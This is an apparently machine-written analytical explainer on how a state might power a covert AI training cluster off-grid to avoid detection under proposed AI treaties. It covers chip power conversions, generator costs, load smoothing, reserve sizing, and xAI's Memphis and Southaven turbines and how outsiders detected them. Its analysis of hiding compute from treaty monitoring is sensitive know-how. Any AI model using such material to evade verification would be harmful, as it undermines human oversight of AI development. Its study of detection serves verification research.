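# Off-grid power for a hidden AI training cluster: gas turbines, diesel generators, hydropower and small reactors

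## Why might a hidden AI cluster need its own power plant, and how large would it be?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and cooling equipment uses more electricity to remove it. By 2025 the largest clusters held more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogs over 500 clusters.

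Some researchers want governments to limit this kind of training by treaty because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. No such treaty is in force, but several drafts share a basic design. States declare their large clusters, inspectors monitor them, and any large cluster outside the system is a violation. The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets the monitoring threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The draft would also ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which the United States and China would move nearly all their chips into licensed data centers and let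 each other's auditors in.

A covert cluster is a large group of AI chips that a state runs without declaring it under an agreement on AI. It needs chips that nobody has counted and electricity to run them.

### How the grid can expose a cluster

A utility meters its customers, so a big new load appears in its records. A training cluster also draws high, steady power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use far less at some hours than at others, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They add that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so inspectors can use a flat 10 MW load to decide where to look, but not to determine what is inside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists energy monitoring, through grid data or sensors, among the ways to find unauthorized data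 centers.

A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which satellites can see. A state could bury the lines, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the digging would be slow and visible from orbit.

A cheating state would not necessarily have to leave the grid. Many states own their utilities and could falsify the records. The false records would have to account for all the power, because generation and consumption on a grid must match from moment to moment, but a state could attribute a cluster's 100 MW to an aluminum smelter. How small a cluster power monitoring can find is also disputed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that it would reveal one of 5,000 chips. A private power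 plant makes most sense if the agreement opens utility records to inspectors, or if the cluster is too big to pass for something else.

Koopmanschap and Barten call concealment from power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale", because a state can generate its own power off the grid. They make this claim in one sentence and give no costs. Whether it holds depends on turbines, fuel, build times and what the plant would look like from above.

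### From chips to megawatts

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the electricity a site uses by drawing one megawatt for an hour. A data center's site load is the total power it draws for chips, networking and cooling.

Published conversions from chips to megawatts differ by a factor of two, mostly because they count different equipment. The lowest figure is for the bare chip, 700 watts for an H100. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. They took this from Nvidia's datasheet for the DGX H100, an eight-chip server that draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. That figure includes each chip's share of the server's ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, but not the building's cooling or the switches that connect servers.

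Koopmanschap and Barten cite the same datasheet and estimate about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The datasheet implies nearly 13 MW, so they seem to have rounded to one kilowatt per chip. The rounding doesn't matter in their paper, which compares facilities in factor-of-ten steps, but it would understate a fuel bill by a fifth or more.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW in March 2025. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip for the whole site.

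| Source | What the figure counts | Kilowatts per H100 | MW for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Chip alone | 0.7 | 70 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Server, rounded down | 1.0 | 100 |
| Scher and Thiergart | Server at its rated maximum | 1.3 | 130 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Colossus) | Whole site | 1.5 | 150 |

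The two estimates that seem to disagree most, 130 MW for 100,000 chips and 10 MW for 10,000, are based on the same number. A power plant has to supply the whole site, so the right figure for sizing one is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about 15% above the figure for the servers alone.

### How many chips could a state hide?

The most detailed published attempt to size a hidden cluster is *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes a scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI development, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

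The group's central estimate of what a state could divert is higher, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. The 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, which would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a stock of 200 million. Members of the group disagreed about this range.

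Two other figures suggest that these sizes are plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, of which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work would trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of US export controls, with a median of 660,000. These smuggled chips are not a hidden cluster, and presumably belong to many buyers who mostly want to run ordinary businesses on them. But the total shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can be moved out of sight even when a government is trying to stop it.

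A hidden cluster would be small compared with what a state could build openly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a declared US national project could assemble around 27 million H100-equivalents.

### The same cluster on newer chips

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so the electricity it needs depends on which chips supply it. If actual H100s supply 500,000 H100-equivalents, the servers need 500,000 × 1.3 kilowatts, or 650 MW. Scher and Thiergart, citing Epoch AI, estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. After four years at that rate, chips would do 1.6^4, or about 6.6, times as much work per watt, and the same computing power would need about 100 MW.

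The rate looks too fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt rose 1.34 times a year across the machines in its dataset. Nvidia rates its DGX H100 at 32 petaflops (32 million billion operations a second) for 10.2 kilowatts, and the successor, the DGX B200, at 72 petaflops for 14.3 kilowatts. Nvidia announced the B200's chips two years after the H100, so work per watt rose 1.6 times in two years, or a little under 1.3 times a year. Newer chips gain more on coarser number formats, so a cheating state that trained in those formats would get closer to the faster rate.

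If energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, power use falls by a factor of about 3.2 over four years, and the 500,000 H100-equivalents need 200 MW instead of 100 MW.

| H100-equivalents | On H100s | Four years newer, at 1.34× a year | Four years newer, at 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 40 MW | 20 MW |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| 660,000 (median smuggling estimate) | 860 MW | 270 MW | 130 MW |
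| 1.5 million (median diversion estimate) | 1,950 MW | 600 MW | 300 MW |

These figures cover only the servers, and cooling and networking add about 15%. The differences across each row matter more. For the same computing power, a state that hid old chips would need a power plant several times larger than a state that hid the latest chips would.

### A 100 MW reference case

A site load of 100 MW is a reasonable standard case for a covert cluster. It would run about 67,000 H100s, or roughly 215,000 to 440,000 H100-equivalents with chips four years newer. The H100 figure falls in the range of 10,000 to 100,000 where Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility. The cluster of newer chips would approach the size of the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

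A cluster of 67,000 H100s is also far larger than a state would need to break the strictest draft treaty. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the cluster would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about ten hours.

Sites of 10 MW and 500 MW are also worth considering. A 10 MW site holds about 6,700 H100s and would pass the same limit in about four days. It can also represent one part of a divided cluster. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites and train across all of them, with some loss of efficiency. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 7.5 MW. A 500 MW site covers the large estimates, such as 1.5 million H100-equivalents on recent chips.

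### What it means to leave the grid, and what it costs

Behind-the-meter generation sits on the customer's side of the utility's meter, and the site may still have a grid connection. An off-grid, or islanded, site runs on local generation alone, with no working grid connection. Only off-grid power keeps a cluster out of the utility's records altogether. In either arrangement, a power station that serves a single user is called a captive plant.

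A power plant's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns per kilowatt-hour of electricity, often stated in British thermal units (Btu). A lower number means a more efficient plant. A perfect machine would need 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour, so a plant with a heat rate of 10,000 is about 34% efficient. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output over a period divided by what it would produce at full power. An off-grid site cannot draw on the grid when a generator fails, so it needs spare generators, which lower its capacity factor. If it installs 150 MW to serve a steady 100 MW, the capacity factor is 67%, and a third of the capacity the owner paid for goes unused.

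Levelized cost puts all of this into one price per megawatt-hour. Strictly, it is every cost over the plant's life, discounted, divided by the discounted output. When output and fuel price stay the same each year, that reduces to:

*Levelized cost = (annual capital charge + annual fixed costs) ÷ annual MWh + heat rate × fuel price*

The annual capital charge is the yearly payment that would repay the construction cost, with interest, over the plant's life. For a construction cost K, an interest rate r and a life of n years, it is K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

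This example uses round numbers to illustrate the cost of power and is not an estimate for any real plant. Suppose the 150 MW of generators cost $1,000 per kilowatt, or $150 million. At 8% interest over 20 years, the capital charge is $15.3 million a year. Staff and maintenance add $3 million a year in fixed costs. If the site uses 100 MW all year, it consumes 876,000 MWh, so capital and fixed costs come to about $21 per MWh. At a heat rate of 10 million Btu per MWh (10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour) and a fuel price of $4 per million Btu, fuel adds $40, for a total of about $61 per MWh.

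Twenty years is a generous assumption for a covert cluster, though. AI chips may last only about five years in heavy use, and a state under chip controls could struggle to replace them. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a project running on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to trace would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the state must write off the plant over five years, the capital charge rises to $37.6 million and the total to about $86 per MWh. The fuel cost stays the same, and the site still needs 24,000 million Btu of fuel every day.

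## What does it take to run a training cluster with no grid behind it?

The cost example above covers generators, staff and fuel. A grid gives its customers backup when a generator fails, as well as other services that don't appear on the bill. An off-grid site has to provide these with its own equipment.

One of these is inertia. Most generators are heavy machines that spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in the United States and 50 in most other countries. When demand jumps, the extra energy at first comes out of the spinning rotors, which slow down. When demand drops, they speed up. The more rotating mass there is, the more slowly the frequency drifts, and the more time plants have to adjust their fuel. The initial drift is:

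*Change in frequency per second = (power imbalance × normal frequency) ÷ (2 × H × capacity of running generators)*

H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply the generators' full output. Suppose H is 3 seconds and a data center's demand suddenly falls by 50 MW. The frequency starts to rise by 0.005 Hz per second on a grid with 100,000 MW of generators running, but by 4 Hz per second on an island with 125 MW, which would push the generators far outside their normal range almost at once.

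Grids absorb much bigger shocks than that. On July 22, 2026, a transmission fault in Virginia caused data centers to switch to backup power, and the grid lost more than 3,000 MW of demand. The event prompted Owens (2026) to call for new reliability rules in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*. The lost demand was about 3% of the load on PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, and operators steadied the system within minutes, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*.

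A grid also supplies fault current, the surge that trips circuit breakers during a short circuit. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, report that engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells deliver only 1.2 to 2 times, so an off-grid site that relies on them alone may not produce enough current to trip its breakers. Gas, diesel, hydroelectric and nuclear plants mostly avoid this problem because they use spinning generators.

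### Why training is a hard load

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, traces the swings to the short cycle that training repeats many times. In each cycle, every chip runs a small batch of data through the model and calculates how the model's parameters should change to reduce its errors, which takes the chip close to its maximum power. The chips then pool their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. During the pooling, most of the arithmetic circuits are unused, and power falls toward the idle level. No chip can start the next cycle until all of them have finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips falls and rises together.

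An H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when this happens, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a server-rack power supply to keep the drop from reaching the grid. The site's total draw falls by a smaller percentage because its other equipment keeps running. If chips account for half the load, an 80% drop in their draw cuts the total by 40%, or 40 MW at a 100 MW site.

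Choukse and colleagues recorded a large training job in which most of the variation in power draw came at 0.2 to 3 Hz, or one swing about every 0.3 to 5 seconds. Larger changes come when a job starts, stops to save its progress or recovers from a fault. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts these at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second for the biggest clusters.

Gas turbines can't follow load swings this fast. They ramp at 10% to 15% of load per minute, according to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026). When the load changes by 40 MW in under a second, a 100 MW set of turbines would need three to four minutes to adjust. Piston engines are faster, at more than 100% a minute, but still too slow.

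The timing of the swings matters as well as their size. A machine that gets small pushes at its natural frequency vibrates harder with each push. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges to worry about. Long transmission lines resonate below 1 Hz, which doesn't matter for a site without them. The other two ranges still apply off the grid and can break generators. Generators in the same plant can swing against one another at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, well within the range of training loads. Turbine shafts twist back and forth at roughly 7 Hz and up, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes smaller, faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power part of the cycle.

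Some generators seem to have broken. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), Malik interviewed more than three dozen power specialists. Several described cranks snapping off small gas engines at data centers. One said that turbines at xAI's Colossus had cracked, and the chief executive of a company that supplies hydrogen for smoothing power said the same of smaller sites in Britain. Many of these sources are anonymous and some sell the remedy, but the engineering gives reason to expect the damage they describe.

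### Smoothing the load

Ghosh and colleagues simulated an off-grid training site whose demand swings between 200 and 300 MW. Eight 40 MW turbines had enough capacity for the peak, but the frequency reached 61.5 Hz. Adding two more turbines helped, but not enough for the researchers to recommend the design.

Batteries fixed the problem when they had the right kind of inverter, the device that turns a battery's direct current into alternating current. A grid-following inverter matches the frequency already on the wires, and adding 50 MW of these did not stop the swings. A grid-forming inverter sets the frequency itself. With 200 MW of grid-forming capacity and only four turbines, voltage and frequency stayed close to normal. However, the simulation tests short-term stability, not energy supply. Four turbines produce at most 160 MW, so a real site would need the full set of turbines as well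 as the batteries, unless it had a great deal of solar power.

Operators have arrived at similar battery sizes through experience. At Colossus 1, Holbrook and colleagues report, demand fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries. They also cite the finance chief of Liberty Energy, a power supplier, who said that battery capacity averages half of gas capacity across its data center customers. At that ratio, the 150 MW plant in the cost example would need 75 MW of batteries. Batteries that could supply that power for an hour would fill about 13 shipping containers and cost $3 million to $4.5 million at the prices Ghosh and colleagues give, before inverters and installation. Wear could raise the cost, as Malik reports that some operators have had to replace batteries within months or weeks.

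Spinning machines are the main alternative. A synchronous condenser is a generator with no engine that the site's own power keeps turning. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) points out that it adds inertia and fault current but does not smooth the load. A flywheel stores energy in a heavy rotor and can release it over a few seconds. These machines are most useful in isolated power systems with few other rotating generators.

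Software can also fill the dips in power draw by running throwaway calculations on idle chips. Choukse and colleagues built a version that slowed training by less than 5%. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips have a built-in power floor that does the same job. In simulation, a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%, and power could still vary by 20% of the chip's rating because short peaks run to 110%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software on a large working cluster removed the training pulses entirely while reducing performance by less than 3%.

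Without a grid, the wasted electricity means burning extra fuel. The cost example already includes that fuel because it assumes a steady 100 MW load, which is what a cluster running this software draws. Batteries would save some of the fuel.

### How many spare generators?

Suppose each generator is available 95% of the time and failures are independent of one another. A 100 MW load needs eight units of 12.5 MW. With *n* units installed, the chance that at least eight are working is:

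*P = sum over k from 8 to n of C(n, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n − k)*

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* working units out of *n*.

| Units installed | Total capacity | Time with at least 100 MW | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 MW | 66.3% | 2,950 |
| 9 | 112.5 MW | 92.9% | 620 |
| 10 | 125 MW | 98.8% | 100 |
| 11 | 137.5 MW | 99.84% | 14 |
| 12 | 150 MW | 99.98% | 1.6 |

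The result depends heavily on the 95% reliability assumed for each unit. An investor quoted in Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers* puts the reliability of any single power plant at about 90%. At that figure, ten units would carry the load 93% of the time and twelve would carry it 99.6% of the time.

The weaker assumption is that generators fail independently. They may all share one gas pipeline, and if it fails for one day in a year, the site loses 24 hours, which is 15 times the loss from all the independent failures of a twelve-unit plant. A thirteenth unit wouldn't help. Only a second pipeline, stored fuel or engines that can burn another fuel would. Load swings can also cause generators to fail together, since they strain every running unit at the same time.

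The Vantage VA2 data center in Sterling, Virginia, is close to the reference case in size and is protected against both kinds of failure. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* lists eight 16.5 MW gas turbines, 132 MW in all, for 96 MW of computing equipment. The site also has 51 diesel generators, and the 40 newer emergency units alone could supply 110 MW. Records from Virginia DEQ (2026), the state's environmental regulator, include two more diesels for a "black start", which means restarting the plant without outside power.

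### Uptime at real sites

VA2's turbines went down on July 16, 2026, and its backup diesel generators ran for almost 24 hours, according to *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (Williams, 2026). If the turbines failed independently and each was out 5% of the time, all eight would be out together about 0.000000004% of the time. Something they shared must have failed, but neither Williams nor Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* identifies it.

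Axios pairs this outage with one at Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe built a campus for OpenAI with a 360 MW gas plant on site. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, citing The Information, says trouble with power and cooling equipment took the campus offline "for days at a time" during its first winter. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* and TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* both attribute the outage to winter weather that hit the liquid cooling. That could have happened on grid power, so Abilene is poor evidence about generators.

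Developers' targets vary widely. The figures below come from Holbrook and colleagues and from Malik.

| Site or target | Uptime | Time lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's requirement for a campus in West Texas | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| Microsoft's grid-powered Atlanta site, as designed | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Average US grid | 99.93% | 6 hours |
| Plans for some sites while off-grid | 99% to 99.9% | 9 to 88 hours |
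| Crusoe and Redwood's solar and battery site in Nevada, with grid backup | 99.2% | 70 hours |
| Some existing data centers, according to one financier | about 80% | 1,750 hours |

The developer told Malik that the extra engineering for Microsoft's West Texas requirement pushed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028. In Atlanta, Microsoft judged the grid reliable enough to do without on-site generation for its AI chips.

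### What an outage costs a training run

Commercial operators pay for uptime because they sell computing by the hour. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of chips serving AI models to customers can earn $100 billion a year. At that rate, a 100 MW site loses about $19,000 a minute while it is down.

A covert cluster that only trains models has no customers to lose. Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its progress, and restart from the latest one after a failure. On average, then:

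*Time lost = length of outage + time to restart + half the interval between checkpoints*

With hourly checkpoints and half an hour to restart, a 24-hour outage delays training by 25 hours, or about 1% of a 100-day run. Fifty one-hour outages would delay it by 100 hours, so frequent short failures can be worse than a single long one. Even at 80% uptime, a 100-day run would finish in about 125 days, plus restarts.

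A site short of power doesn't always have to stop training, either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that cutting a GB200 chip's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts slows it by only 5%. In nine-tenths of the hours when a ten-unit plant falls short, it is missing one generator's worth of power. In those hours, the operator could turn the chips down and lose roughly 6% of their speed. If training stopped in the remaining hours, a plant that falls short 100 hours a year would lose about 15 hours of training.

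So a covert cluster could get by with less reserve than a commercial one. Using ten units instead of twelve would take only about $3 off the $61 per MWh in the cost example, but the larger gain is having two fewer machines to obtain. Even if the cluster could tolerate a day without power, it would still need as much smoothing, because an unsmoothed load can crack the turbines. Off-grid plants also need spare parts and regular service, and a covert site would find it harder than a commercial one to call the manufacturer.

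## What have xAI and other AI companies shown about private power plants?

AI companies have built private power plants much bigger than the 100 MW reference cluster would need. The best documented are the two that xAI has built in and around Memphis, Tennessee, since 2024. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and has since called it SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.

xAI built its own plants because it was in a hurry. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, according to Gaffney (2026), in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*. Gaffney also cites an estimate by Cleanview, the energy-data firm, that AI data centers bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. That is about a tenth of the figure from Holbrook and colleagues, probably because Cleanview counts rent for computing and they count sales of AI services. Even at the lower figure,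 a 100 MW site that waits a year for the grid gives up a billion dollars.

### Memphis: 35 turbines and a permit for 15

On June 5, 2024, the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the world's largest supercomputer in the city. Local officials had negotiated with the company in private for months and told the public little about how it would get its power. This account comes from *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm that has fought the project from the start and now represents the NAACP in court.

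xAI put the cluster, Colossus 1, in a former factory and installed gas turbines on the site. Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to Musk about them, counts at least 16 by June 12, 2024, with a capacity of 105 MW. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the filing that opened its lawsuit, gives the same figures for August. If Pallone's date is right, the turbines arrived within a week of the announcement or before it. An xAI subsidiary had leased the property since March, so the company had time to prepare.

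Neighbors noticed the turbines first and reported them. SELC then asked the county health department on August 1 for any permits, and the department found none. Outsiders therefore knew about the plant within eight weeks of the announcement.

In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. By March 31, the NAACP alleges, it had 35 on the site, with a capacity of 421 MW. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) discovered them on April 9 by photographing the site from the air. Days later, Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 of the 35 were running. SELC flew over again on April 24 with a thermal camera, which shows hot exhaust as bright spots, and the images showed more than 30 turbines running.

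There was already some reason to doubt the mayor. The 35 turbines averaged 12 MW each, so 15 of them would have supplied about 180 MW. Colossus needed about 300 MW that March, so the grid would have had to supply the other 120 MW.

On June 17 SELC gave notice on the NAACP's behalf that it intended to sue. xAI replied the same day that its "temporary power generation units" complied with all applicable laws, Fortune (2025) reports. xAI then removed every turbine for which it had not sought a permit. On July 2 the county approved permits for the 15 turbines in xAI's application. The health department also decided that companies could run temporary turbines without permits.

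### Southaven: from three turbines to 69

Two weeks later, on July 16, 2025, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought the site of a former Duke power station in Southaven, Mississippi. The site is about a mile from Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center, so xAI burns gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity to Tennessee. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did at Colossus 1.

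On July 25 Mayo wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ). Four days later the agency replied that the turbines needed no permit if they stayed on flatbed trailers and left within 12 months. Three turbines were on the site by August 1.

Emails to MDEQ from xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants, show that xAI planned to install 16 turbines as of mid-August and 18, with a capacity of 400.5 MW, as of September 10. Aerial photographs from October 31 show 18 turbines. Trinity told the state on December 11 that nine more would arrive within a week, and photographs from January 3, 2026, show 27.

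The NAACP puts the capacity of those 27 at 495 MW or more, which is probably low. Trinity's total for the first 18 implies that some of the machines have higher ratings than the NAACP uses, and adding the nine later ones to that total gives about 540 MW.

xAI said publicly in January that it was running 27 turbines, which matched the photographs. It then added many more. Taft (2026), in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*, describes emails that SELC obtained from the state through a public records request. They show 19 new turbines between late March and early May, which made 46, and more than 500 MW of new capacity. On July 14 Reuters published a count of 59 turbines for Colossus 2, also from regulators' emails, and most of them were in Southaven, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. By the end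 of the month the state's count was 69. Gaffney gives the plant's capacity in July as about 1,775 MW, which rivals the largest power stations in Mississippi.

xAI was meanwhile seeking approval for a permanent plant. It applied on January 14, 2026, to install 41 turbines, and the state's permit board agreed on March 10. In its statement to the board, which Mississippi Free Press (2026) quotes, xAI professed to believe in "always doing right when no one is looking". The permanent plant will have a capacity of 1.2 GW and will replace the trailers, according to a July 30 statement by SpaceXSI.

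The same statement announced an agreement with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that removal was to start on August 18 and that some units could stay up to five months past their original deadline. *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026) reports that the company had removed the first 11 by August 31.

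### What xAI, the state and the courts have argued

The legal dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a mobile source. US air-pollution law requires permits for large stationary sources and treats mobile ones differently. xAI says that its turbines are mobile and never needed a permit. MDEQ accepted this in its July 2025 letter, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in January 2026 that even portable turbines need permits.

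The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, and asked the court to shut down the turbines until the company had permits. In June the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that cutting power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

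On October 19, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case, writing that the government's security concerns were not relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On October 30, she rejected xAI's own motion. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she disagreed with the company's arguments that the turbines were mobile, that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and that the law allowing citizens to sue polluters was unconstitutional.

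These rulings let the case go ahead but did not settle it, and the judge had not yet decided whether to order a shutdown. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects appeals on both the trailer question and the right of citizens to sue despite the government's objection (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026). On November 30, the Justice Department asked for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

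MDEQ has not changed its position. In Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, an agency spokesperson says that MDEQ is not a party to the case, that the order doesn't bind it, and that it will make sure its policies follow the law once the litigation ends. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the permit board also upheld its approval of the 41 permanent turbines in November, after a two-day hearing.

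Much of the record comes from the NAACP and its lawyers, who have a stake in the case. Their emissions estimates are allegations, but their turbine counts are better supported. The counts rely on photographs and on what xAI's own consultant told the state, and the state later put a higher number in an order.

### How outsiders found the turbines

The state knew about the Southaven turbines from the start. The public did not, and it learned about each batch in a different way.

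| Turbines | When they arrived | How outsiders learned of them | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, first 16 | June to August 2024 | Neighbors saw them | By August 1, 2024 | Up to 7 weeks |
| Memphis, growth to 35 | August 2024 to March 2025 | Photographs from an aircraft | April 9, 2025 | 9 days to 8 months |
| Southaven, first 18 | August to October 2025 | Noise, then photographs from an aircraft | Summer 2025 to October 31 | Weeks to 3 months |
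| Southaven, 9 more | By December 18, 2025 | Aerial photographs | January 3, 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| Southaven, 19 more | Late March to early May 2026 | Emails between the consultant and the state | May 12, 2026 | 1 to 7 weeks |
| Southaven, growth to 69 | May to July 2026 | More emails, then the state's order | July 14 and 30, 2026 | Up to 3 months |

Each delay is the time between a turbine's arrival and the date of the report or photograph. The ranges are wide where a batch of turbines arrived over several months.

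People in Southaven heard the plant before anyone photographed it. SELC dates the first noise complaints to November 2025, but Mississippi Today (2026) reports that residents had complained over the summer, within weeks of the first turbines. The earlier date seems more likely, since SELC's aerial photographs are from October 31, which suggests the plant had already drawn attention.

xAI has since spent heavily on keeping the plant quiet. It put up a $7 million sound wall, and its total spending on muffling has passed $20 million, including an earth barrier and trees, according to Fearn, in *Amazon, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI face lawsuits over data centre noise issues*. People who live more than a mile away still complain of a constant rumble, and some of them are suing.

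Little of the Southaven plant is visible from the road. Gaffney describes black fabric along the fence and a thin line of trees, with exhaust stacks rising above them. The plant was easy to find from the air, and its turbines were easy to count. Thermal cameras could also distinguish running turbines from idle ones, which ordinary photographs could not. On October 31, 2025, at least nine of the 18 turbines were hot. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes similar footage that journalists later took with a drone.

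Satellite photographs may have failed to reveal six of xAI's turbines. The NAACP's lawyers submitted images from February 9, March 3 and April 7, 2026, and counted at least 27 turbines in them. According to SELC's own timeline, xAI added six large turbines in March. If that date is right, the lawyers missed them in the April 7 image, perhaps because they did not check that location. The turbines may also have arrived later than March. Satellites can also detect exhaust, and researchers using one estimated nitrogen oxide emissions about 19 times higher than the permit anticipates, according to Myers (2026), in *Study*.

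The emails gave the best numbers. They listed each turbine and its output, and they showed the increase from 27 to 46 turbines within weeks. They exist because Mississippi required xAI to report what was on the site, and outsiders could read them because the state has a public records law.

MDEQ, the state regulator, was in regular contact with MZX Tech but apparently missed one of the company's construction sites for about six months. In July 2026 the agency realized during a meeting with MZX Tech that the company had already started building on about 30 acres for which it was still requesting water permits. Inspectors confirmed this the next day. They thought work on one of the properties, the site of a planned $20 billion data center, had begun around the start of the year.

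### What other companies have built

Other companies have built on-site power plants too, though most of them are smaller than Southaven and many planned ones do not exist yet.

The Abilene campus that Crusoe built for OpenAI is the closest comparison. UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas* reports that six of its eight buildings were complete by September 10, 2026, and that Epoch AI estimates they total 618 MW. That is about 100 MW per building, so the reference cluster would fill roughly one of them. The site's 360 MW gas plant could not run all six at full power, so Abilene is a precedent for building quickly but not for running off the grid.

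An off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, relies on more than 500 gas engines. If each engine is down 5% of the time and failures are independent, as assumed earlier, about 25 of 500 engines would be down on an average day and almost never more than 40. An operator could cover that with about 8% extra capacity, compared with 50% for the twelve-unit plant in the earlier example, but would have several hundred engines to service.

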